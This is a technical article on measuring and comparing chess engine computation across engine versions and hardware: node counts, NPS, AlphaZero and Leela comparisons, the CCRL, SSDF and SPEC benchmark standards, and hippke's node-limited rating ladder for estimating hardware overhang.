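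The number of nodes needed to reach a given depth also changes between versions of one engine. In a single search from the starting position, Stockfish 10 used 135 million nodes to reach depth 30, and Stockfish 17 used 6.3 million. By depth 49, Stockfish 10 had used about 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17, because newer versions skip far more of the tree. So neither depth nor nodes can serve as a common unit for the two versions.

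The switch to a neural network also changed how much computation each node requires. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers added the network, NNUE, in August 2020 alongside the hand-written evaluation, which they call classical. Recalculating the network's very large first layer for every position would be too slow. A move changes only a few of that layer's inputs, so the engine keeps the previous result and corrects it for the pieces that moved. Only the small later layers need a full calculation.

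Stockfish's developers measured several versions on the same model of processor, a Ryzen 9 3950X:

| Version | Nodes per second | Time per node |
|---|---|---|
| Last version with only the classical evaluation, July 2020 | 2,300,000 | 435 nanoseconds |
| Development version with NNUE, August 2023 | 1,287,575 | 777 nanoseconds |
| The same 2023 version, recalculating the first layer every time | 696,064 | 1,437 nanoseconds |

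The first figure comes from a different test from the other two, and the search had changed in three years, so the comparison between the first two rows is approximate. NPS fell by 44%, and an average node took about 1.8 times as long. Over the same period Stockfish became much stronger. In a tournament between its releases at equal time, version 12, the first with NNUE, finished 174 Elo points above version 11 in one set of openings and 217 points above it in another. Stockfish's release announcement says that version 12 typically wins at least ten times as many game pairs as it loses against version 11. (A pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed.)

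The last two rows show that speed still matters when everything else stays the same. Recalculating the first layer gives the same evaluation more slowly, which made Stockfish about 68 Elo points weaker. A lower NPS therefore means weaker play within one version, but comparing the NPS of two versions doesn't show which is stronger.

Some users feared that if the networks kept growing, a faster opponent would see further ahead and win by tactics. Dietrich Kappe, who develops and tests engines, checked this in *The Great Stockfish NPS Debate* by playing Stockfish 10 against its slower successors. He found that the versions with bigger networks were harder to outsearch.

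The time an NNUE node takes also depends on the processor. According to Stockfish's documentation, NNUE typically runs at about 50% of the classical speed on processors with modern vector instructions. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20200813-0539* (2020) records a change that brought this to 78% on a recent server processor by using newer instructions designed for neural networks. In web browsers the network ran so slowly at first that Lichess, a free chess site, released Stockfish 12 to its users with NNUE turned off.

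A rise in NPS between versions can also mean little. In Uski's thread *Stockfish is accelerating!*, a development version from November 2025 ran at 4.03 million NPS, compared with 3.42 million for Stockfish 17.1 on the same computer. Another programmer, Andreas Matthies, replied that speeds are not comparable between networks of different designs. He had also just corrected an error in how the speed test measured time.

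### AlphaZero, where every node needs a large network

AlphaZero is the extreme case of a program with thick nodes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how this DeepMind program learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes in 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, which represent the current position, the seven before it and details such as castling rights. It returns a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves and a number for the expected result of the game.

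The search follows one line at a time from the current position, without alpha-beta cutoffs. It favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network gives a high probability, and that have led to good results so far. At the end of the line it runs the network on the new position, includes the result in the averages for the moves that led there, and starts again from the current position. Almost every new position therefore needs a full pass through a large network, without the shortcut that makes NNUE fast.

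AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second on four TPUs, which are Google's processors for neural networks. Stockfish 8 searched 70 million on 64 processor threads, 875 times as many. With a minute for each move, AlphaZero could search 4.8 million positions per move and Stockfish 4.2 billion. AlphaZero won 28 games out of 100 and drew the other 72. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), reporting the full evaluation a year later in *AlphaZero*, give 60,000 and 60 million positions a second, a ratio of 1,000. In that 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

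Journalists and developers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same ratio. ChessBase reported that Stockfish had been on a computer running "nearly 900 times faster". According to VentureBeat, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that AlphaZero was a thousand times more efficient in its amount of brute-force calculation. Both conclusions depend on a node being the same amount of work in each program, which it is not. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second on 4 TPUs, so each position took an average of 50 microseconds of one TPU's time. Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second on 64 threads, so each position took an average of 0.9 microseconds of one thread's time. A TPU also does far more arithmetic in a microsecond than a processor thread does, so the gap in work per node is much larger than the gap in time. AlphaZero was very selective about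 which positions it examined, but it may well have done more computation per move than Stockfish.

### The Leela ratio

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a free engine that uses AlphaZero's method and normally runs on a GPU. In 2018 its supporters were reporting victories over Stockfish in which Leela had a fast GPU and Stockfish had one core. Kappe proposed a number to expose such mismatches:

Leela ratio = 875 × Leela's NPS / Stockfish's NPS

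A ratio of 1 means that the two engines' speeds are in the same proportion as AlphaZero's and Stockfish's were in the 2017 match. A higher ratio favours Leela. *Interessanter Blog-Artikel*, a post on a German chess forum, reproduces the July 2018 announcement with an example. On a laptop, Leela ran at 10,000 NPS on a GTX 1070 graphics card and Stockfish 9 ran at 1.41 million NPS on one core, so the ratio was 875 × 10,000/1,410,000 = 6.2. For a ratio of 1, Stockfish would have needed 8.75 million NPS, which would take at least seven such cores.

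Testers adopted the ratio because it took a few minutes to measure and gave them something to adjust. The tester who wrote the German post was satisfied with the 1.5 he got for his own slow graphics card against one processor thread. He advised anyone with a ratio of 2 or 3 to change the number of threads.

But the constant 875 is a convention. It comes from the hardware DeepMind used, and the match did not establish that four TPUs and 64 threads were equal. The 2018 figures would have made it 1,000. If DeepMind had used a single TPU at a quarter of the speed, the constant would have been 3,500 and the laptop's ratio about 25. In corres's 2019 thread *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"*, the engine programmer Andrew Grant called the ratio useful for a naive comparison of test set-ups but useless for deciding what is balanced. Kappe agreed, calling his own formula naive and outdated, and said he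 looked forward to a successor so that he could stop defending it.

The ratio can also change on the same hardware. Kai Laskos pointed out in the same thread that, on the same GPU, the ratio is lower in games of about a minute than in games of about an hour. A smaller Leela network runs faster and raises the ratio, even if it plays worse. If a tester replaced Stockfish 9 with a version whose network halved its NPS, the laptop's ratio would double to 12.4, as if its processor had become slower.

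### Parity by arithmetic, price or power

Matching the two machines by peak FLOP/s gives Stockfish credit for floating-point circuits it hardly uses, although the method seems more objective. According to SPEC, NNUE does most of its calculation in low-precision fixed-point arithmetic (whole numbers with an assumed decimal point). Canbaz gave up on the Leela ratio because he saw no proof that it equalized anything. He looked instead at V-Ray, a program that renders images on either kind of processor. In that test, two Xeon server processors were about as fast as one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. He doubted that the result was very useful for chess, since some processors do badly at rendering.

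Price lets buyers compare any two machines. In JohnW's 2020 thread *How do you know if your cpu is equal to your gpu?*, a contributor called Ozymandias suggested comparing the full cost of two systems, including electricity. One would have an expensive processor and motherboard with a cheap graphics card, and the other the reverse. He also conceded that a new generation of graphics cards or processors could soon change the result. For the 2018 match, such a comparison would have to cover several kinds of hardware. Stockfish ran on two 22-core Xeon processors, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. AlphaZero had 44 processor cores and four TPUs, each roughly as fast for this purpose as a Titan V graphics card.

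Power has the advantage of being a physical quantity. A machine that draws 300 watts for 10 seconds uses 3,000 joules, the same as one that draws 100 watts for 30 seconds. Giving two engines equal energy is a reasonable way to match them on hardware of the same age. But energy is a poor measure of computation across decades, because newer processors do far more work per joule.

These methods measure what a budget buys, what an electricity supply can run, or what a chip could do at best. None measures how many operations either engine performed. Another contributor to JohnW's thread argued that a match doesn't need parity. Testers had always rated chess computers with very different processors in one pool, and he thought the games were valid as long as the testers described the hardware.

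### When a node count can stand in for compute

A node count is proportional to the work done, regardless of the machine, if the engine, its version, its network and its counting rule stay the same. The hash table size and number of threads should also match, and the positions should be similar.

Comparing node counts between two versions of an engine requires a conversion rate, found by timing both versions on the same processor. Taking the Ryzen figures at face value, the classical version of Stockfish searches 100 million nodes in 43.5 seconds. The 2023 version searches 56 million in the same time, so on that processor 56 million of its nodes are equivalent to 100 million classical nodes. At the 78% in NCM's record, the equivalent would be 78 million. A conversion rate must therefore be reported with the processor used, just as a time in reference-machine seconds must be reported with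 the program used.

Using an old NPS figure requires similar details: the engine version, whether it counted quiescence nodes, and how many processors it ran on. Without them, Hyatt's order of magnitude is a sensible margin of error. AlphaZero and Stockfish are so different that no processor runs both well, so timing them side by side doesn't give a fair way to convert between their nodes. Comparing their compute requires estimating the operations in each node, as with Deep Blue's chess chips.

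## The reference machine and the benchmark program

A reference machine gives testers with different computers a common unit of thinking time. The method has four steps:

1. Choose one computer as the reference machine.
2. Run a fixed benchmark program on it and record the time, *r*.
3. Run the same program on another computer and record that time, *t*.
4. Multiply the thinking time set for the reference machine by *t*/*r* to get the thinking time for the other computer.

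If the benchmark program takes 48 seconds on the reference machine and 24 seconds on a newer computer, 40 minutes on the reference machine are equivalent to 20 minutes on the newer one. An engine does the same amount of work in both cases, provided that the newer computer speeds it up as much as it speeds up the benchmark program.

### CCRL's first standard

The Computer Chess Rating Lists, or CCRL, combine games that a group of testers run on their own computers. Their original standard was 40 moves in 40 minutes on an Athlon 64 3800+ at 2.4 GHz. In January 2007 CCRL switched to a dual-core Athlon X2 4600+, which had the same benchmark result, so the formula stayed the same. The benchmark was the speed test built into Crafty 19.17, which took 48 seconds on either Athlon:

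T = 40 × (seconds for the Crafty benchmark) / 48

T is the number of minutes for every 40 moves. A computer that takes 55 seconds gets 40 × 55/48 = 45.8 minutes, rounded to 46. For two faster lists, CCRL replaced 48 with 160 or 480, which gives 12 or 4 minutes on the Athlon. The table applies the 40-minute formula to times that CCRL's testers and readers reported.

| Computer | Crafty benchmark, seconds | Minutes for 40 moves |
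|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4, 3.0 GHz | 68 | 57 |
| Pentium M, 2.0 GHz | 50 | 42 |
| Athlon reference machine, 2.4 GHz | 48 | 40 |
| Core Duo | 38 | 32 |
| Core 2 Duo E6600, overclocked to 3.33 GHz | 28 | 23 |

Every tester had to use the same compiled file of Crafty, since another version might run slightly faster or slower. The file used only one core, and Kirill Kryukov, the administrator of CCRL's forum, explained that this would let single-processor engines search a comparable number of nodes on every machine, however many cores it had. An engine that can use four cores does more work in the same time, and CCRL treats this extra work as an advantage of the engine that its rating should reflect.

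CCRL also controls some things that the benchmark does not measure. All engines in a match normally get hash tables of the same size, either 128 or 256 megabytes. Engines running on two processors get twice as much, and those on four get four times as much. Testers turn off pondering, which is searching during the opponent's turn, because the engine's clock does not record that work.

The calculated time is only approximate. In the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, the tester Nathanael Russell reported a Crafty time of 17 seconds on an i7 processor, for which the formula gives 14.2 minutes. He mistakenly divided by 1.2 an extra time and got 11.8 minutes, but he played at 15 minutes because the processor's clock dropped by 100 MHz when all four cores were busy. A benchmark run alone on one core does not measure this slowdown.

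### The 2020 standard and its node count

Around New Year 2020 CCRL changed its long time control to 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K at 3.5 GHz, a processor from 2013. It also replaced Crafty with Stockfish 10. A tester gave the reference figures in Banks's thread *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (22nd August 2020)*. The i7-4770K takes 2,054 milliseconds to search 3,939,338 nodes, which is 1,917,886 nodes per second. The formula is now:

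T = 15 × (milliseconds for the Stockfish 10 benchmark) / 2054

A computer that takes 1,500 milliseconds therefore gets 10.95, or about 11 minutes.

The time varies between computers, but the node count must be exactly 3,939,338. On one thread, the same version of Stockfish with the same settings visits the same nodes in the benchmark positions on any machine. Another version would order or discard some moves differently, so over millions of nodes its total would almost certainly differ. Running several threads would also change the count. A matching total therefore shows that the tester ran the right program on one thread.

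It does not show how the program was compiled. A version compiled for a newer processor visits the same nodes in less time, so its user gets a shorter thinking time. This error is probably small for Stockfish 10, which has only a hand-written evaluation and so gains little from this.

A larger error can arise because engines have changed since the benchmark was chosen. According to *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), CCRL still uses the i7-4770K and Stockfish 10. But Stockfish and many of its rivals now evaluate positions with neural networks, whose speed depends heavily on a processor's vector instructions. Suppose two computers take equally long over the Stockfish 10 benchmark, but with neural-network evaluation (NNUE) one runs at 50% of its classical speed and the other at 78%. CCRL's formula gives them the same thinking time, although the second searches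 1.56 times as many nodes. CCRL's testers reduce this error by using engine versions compiled for AVX2, an older set of vector instructions, where available, so that newer instructions go unused even on processors that have them.

### Two speed ratios for the same machines

CCRL changed the time controls for its long list and its blitz list, which is for fast games, at the same time. The long time control went from 40 minutes to 15, which implies that the i7-4770K is 40/15 = 2.67 times as fast as the Athlon. The blitz time control went from 4 minutes to 2, which implies a ratio of only 2.

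The ratio of 2.67 is closer to the measured speeds. It corresponds to a Crafty time of 18 seconds, and Russell's overclocked processor, from the same Haswell generation as the i7-4770K, took 17. A ratio of 2.67 would have made the new blitz time 1 minute 30 seconds. In Simon's thread *CCRL adapted TC to current hardware*, the tester Gabor Szots explained that very few programs that run engine matches accept fractions of a minute. None of the three he used allowed 1 minute 30 seconds. The blitz standard therefore gives engines a third more time than an exact conversion would.

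Each tester must also round their own time. Another contributor to the thread, Alayan, pointed out that anything from 1 minute 30 seconds to 2 minutes 30 seconds rounds to 2 minutes. Engines get 33% too much time on a computer at the lower end of that range and 20% too little on one at the upper end. They can therefore do 67% more work on one computer than on another in games that the list treats as equivalent. In the long list, rounding to 15 minutes produces a difference of at most 7%.

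This uncertainty matters less for ranking engines, because both engines in a game get the same time, so rounding changes the result only if one of them benefits more than the other. A CCRL tester replied to Alayan that the vast majority of engines perform the same at short and long time controls, and that the blitz list was only meant to give a quick approximation of strength. The uncertainty matters more for anyone who uses a rating to measure strength at a known amount of compute, as hippke did in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Stockfish gained 218 Elo points from eight times the thinking time in its developers' tests, so 67% more time might be worth about 50.

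By September 2026, CCRL had added another source of variation by including games with 15 minutes for the whole game plus 10 seconds per move in its long list. In a 40-move game, this gives an engine up to 21 minutes 40 seconds, 44% more than the older rule of 15 minutes per 40 moves. In an 80-move game, it gives up to 28 minutes 20 seconds, slightly less than the 30 minutes under the older rule.

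### Engines that run on a graphics card

A processor benchmark cannot set the thinking time for an engine that does most of its work on a graphics card. Alayan gave an example with two testers who own the same card but different processors. The benchmark sets the thinking time at 2 minutes for the tester with the faster processor and 3 minutes for the other. An ordinary engine does about the same amount of work on either computer. Leela runs on the card, so it does 50% more work on the computer with the slower processor and will seem stronger there.

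A faster graphics card causes the opposite problem. It lets Leela do more work in the same time, but the processor benchmark and the thinking time stay the same. A CCRL tester called testing engines that use graphics cards "a minefield". In early 2020 only one tester was doing it, with an RTX 2080 card, so there were no differences between cards to correct. CCRL now rates the engine and card together and includes the card in the engine's name, as in "Lc0 0.32.1 RTX 5050" for a version of Leela.

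### The Swedish alternative

The Swedish list, SSDF, rates each program together with the machine it runs on. Its statement of procedure, which a contributor quoted in the thread *CCRL Chess Engine Match Standards. How obsolete are they?* (2019), sets a time control of 40 moves in two hours, then 20 moves in each further hour. In matches between PC programs, each program runs on its own PC, and the two PCs are connected by a cable. The testers do not shorten the thinking time on faster computers, so they need no benchmark program or conversion formula.

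The same program can therefore appear more than once, as Genius 3.0 did in 1995. In the list quoted in that thread, Stockfish 9 had 3494 points on a 3.6 GHz Ryzen 1800X and 3446 on an older 2.4 GHz Q6600. Stockfish 8 had 3432 and 3418 on the same two processors. The margins of error were about 25 to 50 points, so the gaps of 48 and 14 points are weak evidence of how much the faster processor helped.

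SSDF's approach makes clear what a rating refers to, but changes in the top rating combine hardware and software progress, as in the 2008 jump. According to AI Impacts, SSDF had moved some programs from a 1,200 MHz Athlon with 256 megabytes of memory to a Q6600 with 2 gigabytes, so they gained memory as well as speed. Under CCRL's rules, the testers would have cut the thinking time to offset the faster processor.

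The contributor who quoted SSDF's procedure thought CCRL's standard was obsolete and misleading because it still referred to a processor from 2005. Another replied that CCRL explained its scaling openly and that ratings were relative to the pool of opponents. An old reference machine does not by itself make the scaling less accurate. The complaint that the standard was misleading was fairer, since the label "40/40" could mean 15 minutes on a tester's computer. CCRL largely fixed this six months later by switching to "40/15".

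### SPEC's reference machine

SPEC takes more care than CCRL to keep the work identical between machines. SPEC announced that its newest processor benchmark suite, CPU 2026, came out in May 2026 with 52 benchmarks, up from 43. The suite's reference machine is a Lenovo ThinkSystem HR330A from 2019, which has an Ampere processor. SPEC gives this machine a separate reference time for each program, so the machine scores about 1 on all of them.

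In *SPEC CPU* (2026), Madhav, Lee and colleagues explain how SPEC turns ordinary software into benchmarks. The developers replace true random numbers with a fixed pseudo-random sequence. They also replace sorting routines that may order tied items differently on different systems, since this could change which code the program runs. They remove code written for particular processors, and aim for the program to spend at least 95% of its time in its own code rather than in the operating system's.

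These changes make the comparison fairer but the programs less realistic. For example, SPEC took its chess benchmark from Stockfish 15 and replaced processor-specific code with portable code. The version that players download keeps the processor-specific code because it is faster.

SPEC distributes source code instead of a compiled file, so compiler settings also affect the score. SPEC publishes two sets of results for the reference machine, one with simple settings and one with settings tuned for each program. Tuning cut Stockfish's time from 1,259 to 1,099 seconds, a 15% increase in speed. A Python interpreter sped up by 38%, and several programs did not speed up.

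SPEC combines the scores with a geometric mean, so the choice of reference machine does not affect comparisons. Suppose computer A takes 10 and 40 seconds on two programs, and computer B takes 20 seconds on each. With B as the reference, A scores 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so A looks faster than B. With A as the reference, B scores 0.5 and 2, so B looks faster. The geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 0.5, or 1, in both cases, so the two computers are rated equal whichever is the reference.

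SPEC offers no formula for converting scores from its previous collection of programs, CPU 2017, to the current one, because the correlation between scores on the two is far from perfect. Linking two computers from different decades therefore requires running the same programs on both, or on a chain of machines in between.

### Does one speed ratio fit every program?

CCRL's method assumes that if one program runs twice as fast on a new machine, so does every other. SPEC's results can be used to check this. SPEC published a test of an AmpereOneM, a 192-core server processor from 2025, running 192 copies of each program at once. Dividing the reference machine's time for one copy by the AmpereOneM's time gives the speed ratio per copy.

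| Program | Reference machine, seconds | AmpereOneM, seconds | Speed ratio per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ns3, a network simulator | 613 | 135 | 4.5 |
| Stockfish | 1,259 | 335 | 3.8 |
| ntest, which plays Othello | 591 | 247 | 2.4 |
| gcc, a compiler | 685 | 444 | 1.5 |
| zstd, which compresses data | 643 | 513 | 1.3 |

Even the two game-playing programs have very different speed ratios. Stockfish does 15 minutes of the reference machine's work in 4.0 minutes on one core of the AmpereOneM, while the Othello program takes 6.3. A tester who timed the Othello program to set Stockfish's thinking time would give Stockfish 57% too much. Using the average ratio for all 14 programs in this group, 2.2, would give it even more. Some of the variation probably arises because the 192 copies on the AmpereOneM compete for memory, while the reference machine ran only one copy at a time.

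Arza, Ceberio and colleagues (2023) tested the same assumption, that one speed ratio between two machines fits all programs, in *On the Fair Comparison of Optimization Algorithms in Different Machines*. They wanted to help researchers compare a new algorithm with an old one when they have only the old one's published results and running time. The new algorithm should run for as long as its machine would need to repeat the old algorithm's run exactly. If the assumption holds, a researcher can estimate this time from any other program's speed on the two machines.

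To test this, they ran four search algorithms on 16 problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. They timed the 64 runs on each of eight computers and correlated the times for every pair of computers. The average correlation was 0.99. However, a long task takes a long time on any computer, so if the tasks differ enough in length, the correlation can be close to 1 even when some of the ratios are wrong by tens of per cent.

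A researcher usually has no access to the old machine, so Arza and colleagues estimated speeds from PassMark, a public benchmark with scores for over 3,500 processors. On their eight computers, the total time for the 64 runs fell roughly in a straight line as the single-thread score rose. This gave them a formula for the equivalent time:

t₂ = t₁ × (3223.49 − s₂) / (3223.49 − s₁) × γ

Here *t*₁ is the old running time, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores of the old and new machines. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary estimate, which may be too long or too short. A smaller γ makes it less likely that the new algorithm gets too much time.

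In one of their examples, a published algorithm ran for 486 seconds on a processor with a score of 1219, and the new machine scored 1012. The ordinary estimate is 486 × 2211.49/2004.49 = 536 seconds. To keep the chance of allowing too much time to 1%, they allowed only 314 seconds, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.585. In another example, a 10% chance corresponds to a γ of about 0.81. They found these values by repeatedly leaving two computers and one task out of the data, fitting the line to the rest, and counting how often the prediction for the missing task was too long.

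They preferred short times because these can only hurt the new algorithm, so a win is still convincing. They showed the danger of too much time by comparing a random search with itself and giving one copy 32% longer. Their statistical test should have found a false difference about 5% of the time, but it did so more than twice as often.

Each problem still carries a 1% risk that the new algorithm was given too much time, so they also adjusted the test. The test counts the problems on which the old algorithm did better, leaving out ties. In one comparison, the old algorithm did better on 4 out of 17. If the two algorithms were equally good, the chance of 4 or fewer would be 2.5%. But with correct times, the old algorithm might have won 5 or more, some of which it lost because the new one ran too long. The adjusted test adds the probability of this, which raises the figure to 3.3%. That is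 still below the usual 5% limit, so they concluded that the new algorithm was better.

The adjustment treats errors on different problems as independent, which Arza and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. All the times depend on the same two machines, so if the estimated speed ratio is too high for one problem, it is likely too high for the others. Similarly, if a CCRL tester uses a wrong ratio, playing more games on that computer does not average out the error.

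The formula did about as well on five other processors and four new tasks, which included finding prime numbers and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. But all these machines were fairly similar. By the formula's estimate, the fastest of the original eight was only about 2.6 times as fast as the slowest. The straight line gives negative times for scores above 3223, so Arza and colleagues advise against using it for scores above 2185 or below 411. Their method applies only to single-threaded programs whose speed depends mainly on the processor, not on memory or a graphics card.

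The formula is therefore unreliable for comparing the speed of a 1990s computer with that of a current one. Differences in caches, word length and vector instructions can each change the speed ratio for one program much more than for another. The safest benchmark is the program whose work the tester wants to convert, run on both machines.

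## Giving a modern engine the time budget of an older computer

A tester can estimate how well a modern chess engine would have played on an older computer, such as a 1990s PC, by running it on a fast computer and stopping each search once it has done as much work as the older machine could have done. hippke tried this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) and again in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), which describes the steps in more detail. A hardware overhang exists when enough computing power is available but programs do not yet use it well. hippke wanted to measure the overhang in chess to help estimate how large it might be elsewhere in AI.

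### From one rating to a ladder

hippke started from a published rating. CCRL gave 3302 points to Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 without a neural network. hippke took this rating to apply to a 2.4 GHz Athlon playing 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 22.5 seconds a move. Stockfish 8 ran at 721,000 NPS on a similar Athlon at 2.2 GHz, from which hippke estimated 777,000 for the faster one. The rating of 3302 therefore corresponded to 777,000 × 22.5, or about 17.5 million nodes per move.

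For simplicity, hippke assumed a newer computer with ten times the Athlon's speed, which is typical of a four-core processor from 2020. Such a computer searches 17.5 million nodes in about 2.24 seconds, so 40 moves take 90 seconds. hippke then had Stockfish 8 play 100 games against itself, with 90 seconds for one side and 45 for the other. The side with more time came out 14 Elo points ahead, so the rating for half the work is 3302 − 14 = 3288. hippke kept halving the time and repeating the match, and raised the number of games to 1,000 in the lower half of the series.

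| Nodes per move | Rating | Loss from the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | |
| 8,738,000 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369,000 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185,000 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,100 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,100 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

### Diminishing returns

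The engine lost 97 points in total over the first four halvings, 403 over the next four and 899 over the last four. Extra computation therefore helps an engine much more when it has little than when it already has a lot.

Doubling the nodes helps less at high node counts partly because strong engines draw most of their games. An engine can win only if its opponent makes a serious mistake, and mistakes become rarer as both sides search further. *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes* (Blass, 2018) reports that Stockfish with 102.4 million nodes per move won 11 games, lost 3 and drew 86 against itself with half as many, a lead of only 28 Elo points. With 12,500 nodes against 6,250, the lead was 286 points.

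Returns diminish only after the first few doublings, however. Blass noticed that Stockfish gained only 40 points when going from 100 nodes to 200. Kai Laskos replied that this result means little, because Stockfish obeys a node limit only to within about 1,000 nodes. He repeated the test with Critter 1.6, which obeys the limit exactly, and played 4,000 games for each doubling. Critter gained 108 points from 100 nodes to 200 and 404 points from 800 to 1,600. After that the gains fell steadily, to 201 points from 25,600 to 51,200. The share of draws rose from about 2% to 31%.

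The point at which returns become small also depends on the engine. In an earlier experiment with the engine Houdini 3, the gain from a doubling fell below 70 points at about 4 million nodes per move, compared with about 1 million in hippke's ladder. Christiano asked hippke whether the flattening was a property of chess or of what programmers choose to optimize. hippke answered that developers tune engines for tournament games, with many millions of nodes per move, and test most changes in fast games with a few million. Probably nobody optimizes for much smaller searches.

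Other tests support the overall shape of the ladder. In *nodes match results*, Blass (2021) played Stockfish against itself, giving one side ten times as many nodes. Each match had 40 games, which together covered all 20 of White's possible first moves. The last column gives the difference expected from hippke's ladder, interpolated between its steps.

| Nodes per move | Score of the stronger side | Elo difference | Difference on hippke's ladder |
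|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 against 5,000 | 39.5 out of 40 | 759 | 783 |
| 500,000 against 50,000 | 33 out of 40 | 269 | 325 |
| 5 million against 500,000 | 27 out of 40 | 127 | 183 |

The individual steps are much less reliable. Critter's gains changed smoothly, whereas hippke's jump from 53 to 175 and back to 86. *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (Feh, 2020) reports 1,000 games in which Stockfish 11 was 244 points weaker with 120,000 nodes than with 360,000. The ladder gives a difference of about 112. The top of the ladder also looks too flat. In tests by Stockfish's developers, eight times the thinking time added 218 points, but the ladder shows a gain of only 62 from 2.2 million to 17.5 million nodes. The choice of openings may explain part of this gap. The example command hippke published specifies no openings, and strong engines draw very often from the normal starting position.

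### Testing the anchor

The ladder's starting point combines two CCRL standards. The 15-minute limit applies to the i7-4770K. On the Athlon, engines had 40 minutes for 40 moves, or 60 seconds a move.

Using either computer's speed with its own time control gives a much larger number of nodes per move. The Athlon's total is 777,000 nodes per second × 60 seconds = 46.6 million. For the i7-4770K, CCRL's own benchmark speed with Stockfish 10 gives 1,917,886 × 22.5 = 43.2 million. rebel13.nl's *Computer Chess Benchmark List* gives a speed of 2,144,000 for Stockfish 9 on an i5-4690K, a closely related processor with the same clock rate, which would give 48 million. Stockfish 8 may run at a slightly different speed from versions 9 and 10, but 17.5 million is clearly too low, by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.7.

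This large error in nodes has only a small effect on the ratings because doublings add fewer points at higher node counts. The correct starting point is about 1.4 doublings above hippke's. The top doubling in the ladder adds 14 points, so 1.4 more of the same size would add about 20, and every rating in the table should be about 20 points lower. The difference would be about 100 points if a doubling at this level added as much as in the Stockfish developers' test.

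hippke put Kasparov's strength at 2850, which falls at about 83,000 nodes per move on the original ladder. Lowering all the ratings by 20 points moves it to 89,000 nodes, and lowering them by 100 moves it to 123,000.

### Tests with a fixed number of nodes

A tester can tell the engine to stop after a fixed number of nodes instead of shortening its thinking time. The speed of the tester's computer then doesn't affect the result. Meloni used this method in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (2021) to test Stockfish 13 on one core, with limits from 1 to 256 million nodes per move.

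Meloni linked his results to the Swedish list, SSDF, because its testers had calibrated it with hundreds of games between computers and people. On that list, the engine Fruit 2.2.1 was rated 2830 on a 1,200 MHz Athlon with two hours for 40 moves. Meloni's PC was about six times as fast, so he gave Fruit 19 minutes. When Fruit was much too strong or too weak for Stockfish at a given limit, he matched Stockfish against itself at a different limit. He ran more than 110,000 games, most of them with fewer than 500,000 nodes per move.

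Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 nodes per move to beat Fruit, close to the 83,000 that hippke found for Stockfish 8 at a similar rating. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since Stockfish 13 had a neural network and Stockfish 8 did not. Meloni also tested version 13 with the network turned off. Below about 800 nodes, the network was no better than the hand-written evaluation. In very long searches, the engine with the network needed only a sixteenth as many nodes to play as well as it did without. At 64 million nodes, the network made it about 100 rating points stronger, but only 50 to 60 points stronger at equal time, because it searched fewer nodes per second. In *The Stockfish ELO problem* (Jouni and Kominek, 2022), Kominek reported the same relationship between the two evaluations in Stockfish 15.

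Meloni compared these counts with 200 million nodes per move for Deep Blue, but Deep Blue searched 200 million nodes per second, or about 36 billion in three minutes.

Roman Zhukov made a more extreme comparison in a thread with Drost (2020), *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*. He played a Stockfish version from April 2020, which did not yet use a neural network, against Fruit 2.1 from 2005. Stockfish searched an average of 187,000 nodes per move, which a computer running at about 1,000 NPS could search in three minutes. Fruit searched 275 million, nearly 1,500 times as many. Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11, a lead of 151 rating points. If Fruit 2.1 was at least as strong as version 2.2.1 on the old Athlon, Stockfish played at about 2980 or better on the Swedish scale. hippke's ladder gives about 3000 for the older Stockfish 8 with the same number of nodes.

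Feh's results suggest a lower rating than the ladder does. He limited Stockfish 11 to 120,000 nodes per move and played it against Gaviota 1.0, which is rated 2861 on CCRL's list. Stockfish came out 31 points ahead, but Gaviota had only about a third of its usual time, which Feh thought would lower its rating by at most 150 to 200 points. That puts Stockfish 11 at roughly 2690 to 2890 on CCRL's scale. The ladder gives about 2940 for Stockfish 8, which should be the weaker engine.

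Some of the difference may come from the fixed limit itself. With a normal clock, an engine can spend longer on difficult moves and choose a good moment to stop. Under a fixed limit, it may have to stop partway through comparing two moves. Feh guessed in the same discussion (Laskos and Kaufman, 2020, *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*) that this makes an engine about 100 points weaker in fast games. He also recommended using a few thousand different openings, because an engine with a fixed limit always plays the same move in the same position, so repeating an opening can repeat the whole game.

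### From nodes to years

hippke dated the ladder in two ways. In 2020, hippke converted Stockfish's speed into MIPS and then looked up processors with that rating. Kasparov's level came out at 68 MIPS, which a 100 MHz 486 of 1994 could provide. hippke estimated that the compute figures were off by perhaps 20%, and certainly less than 50%, and that the dates could be wrong by up to two years.

hippke used measured nodes per second (NPS) instead of MIPS for the 2021 version and arrived at 1997. Ordinary PC engines reached the same level in about 2006, so Stockfish 8 was roughly ten years ahead. hippke considered measured speeds more reliable than MIPS, partly because they include the effect of slow memory, but warned that the match between nodes and years could be wrong by "a factor of a few" for years before 2000.

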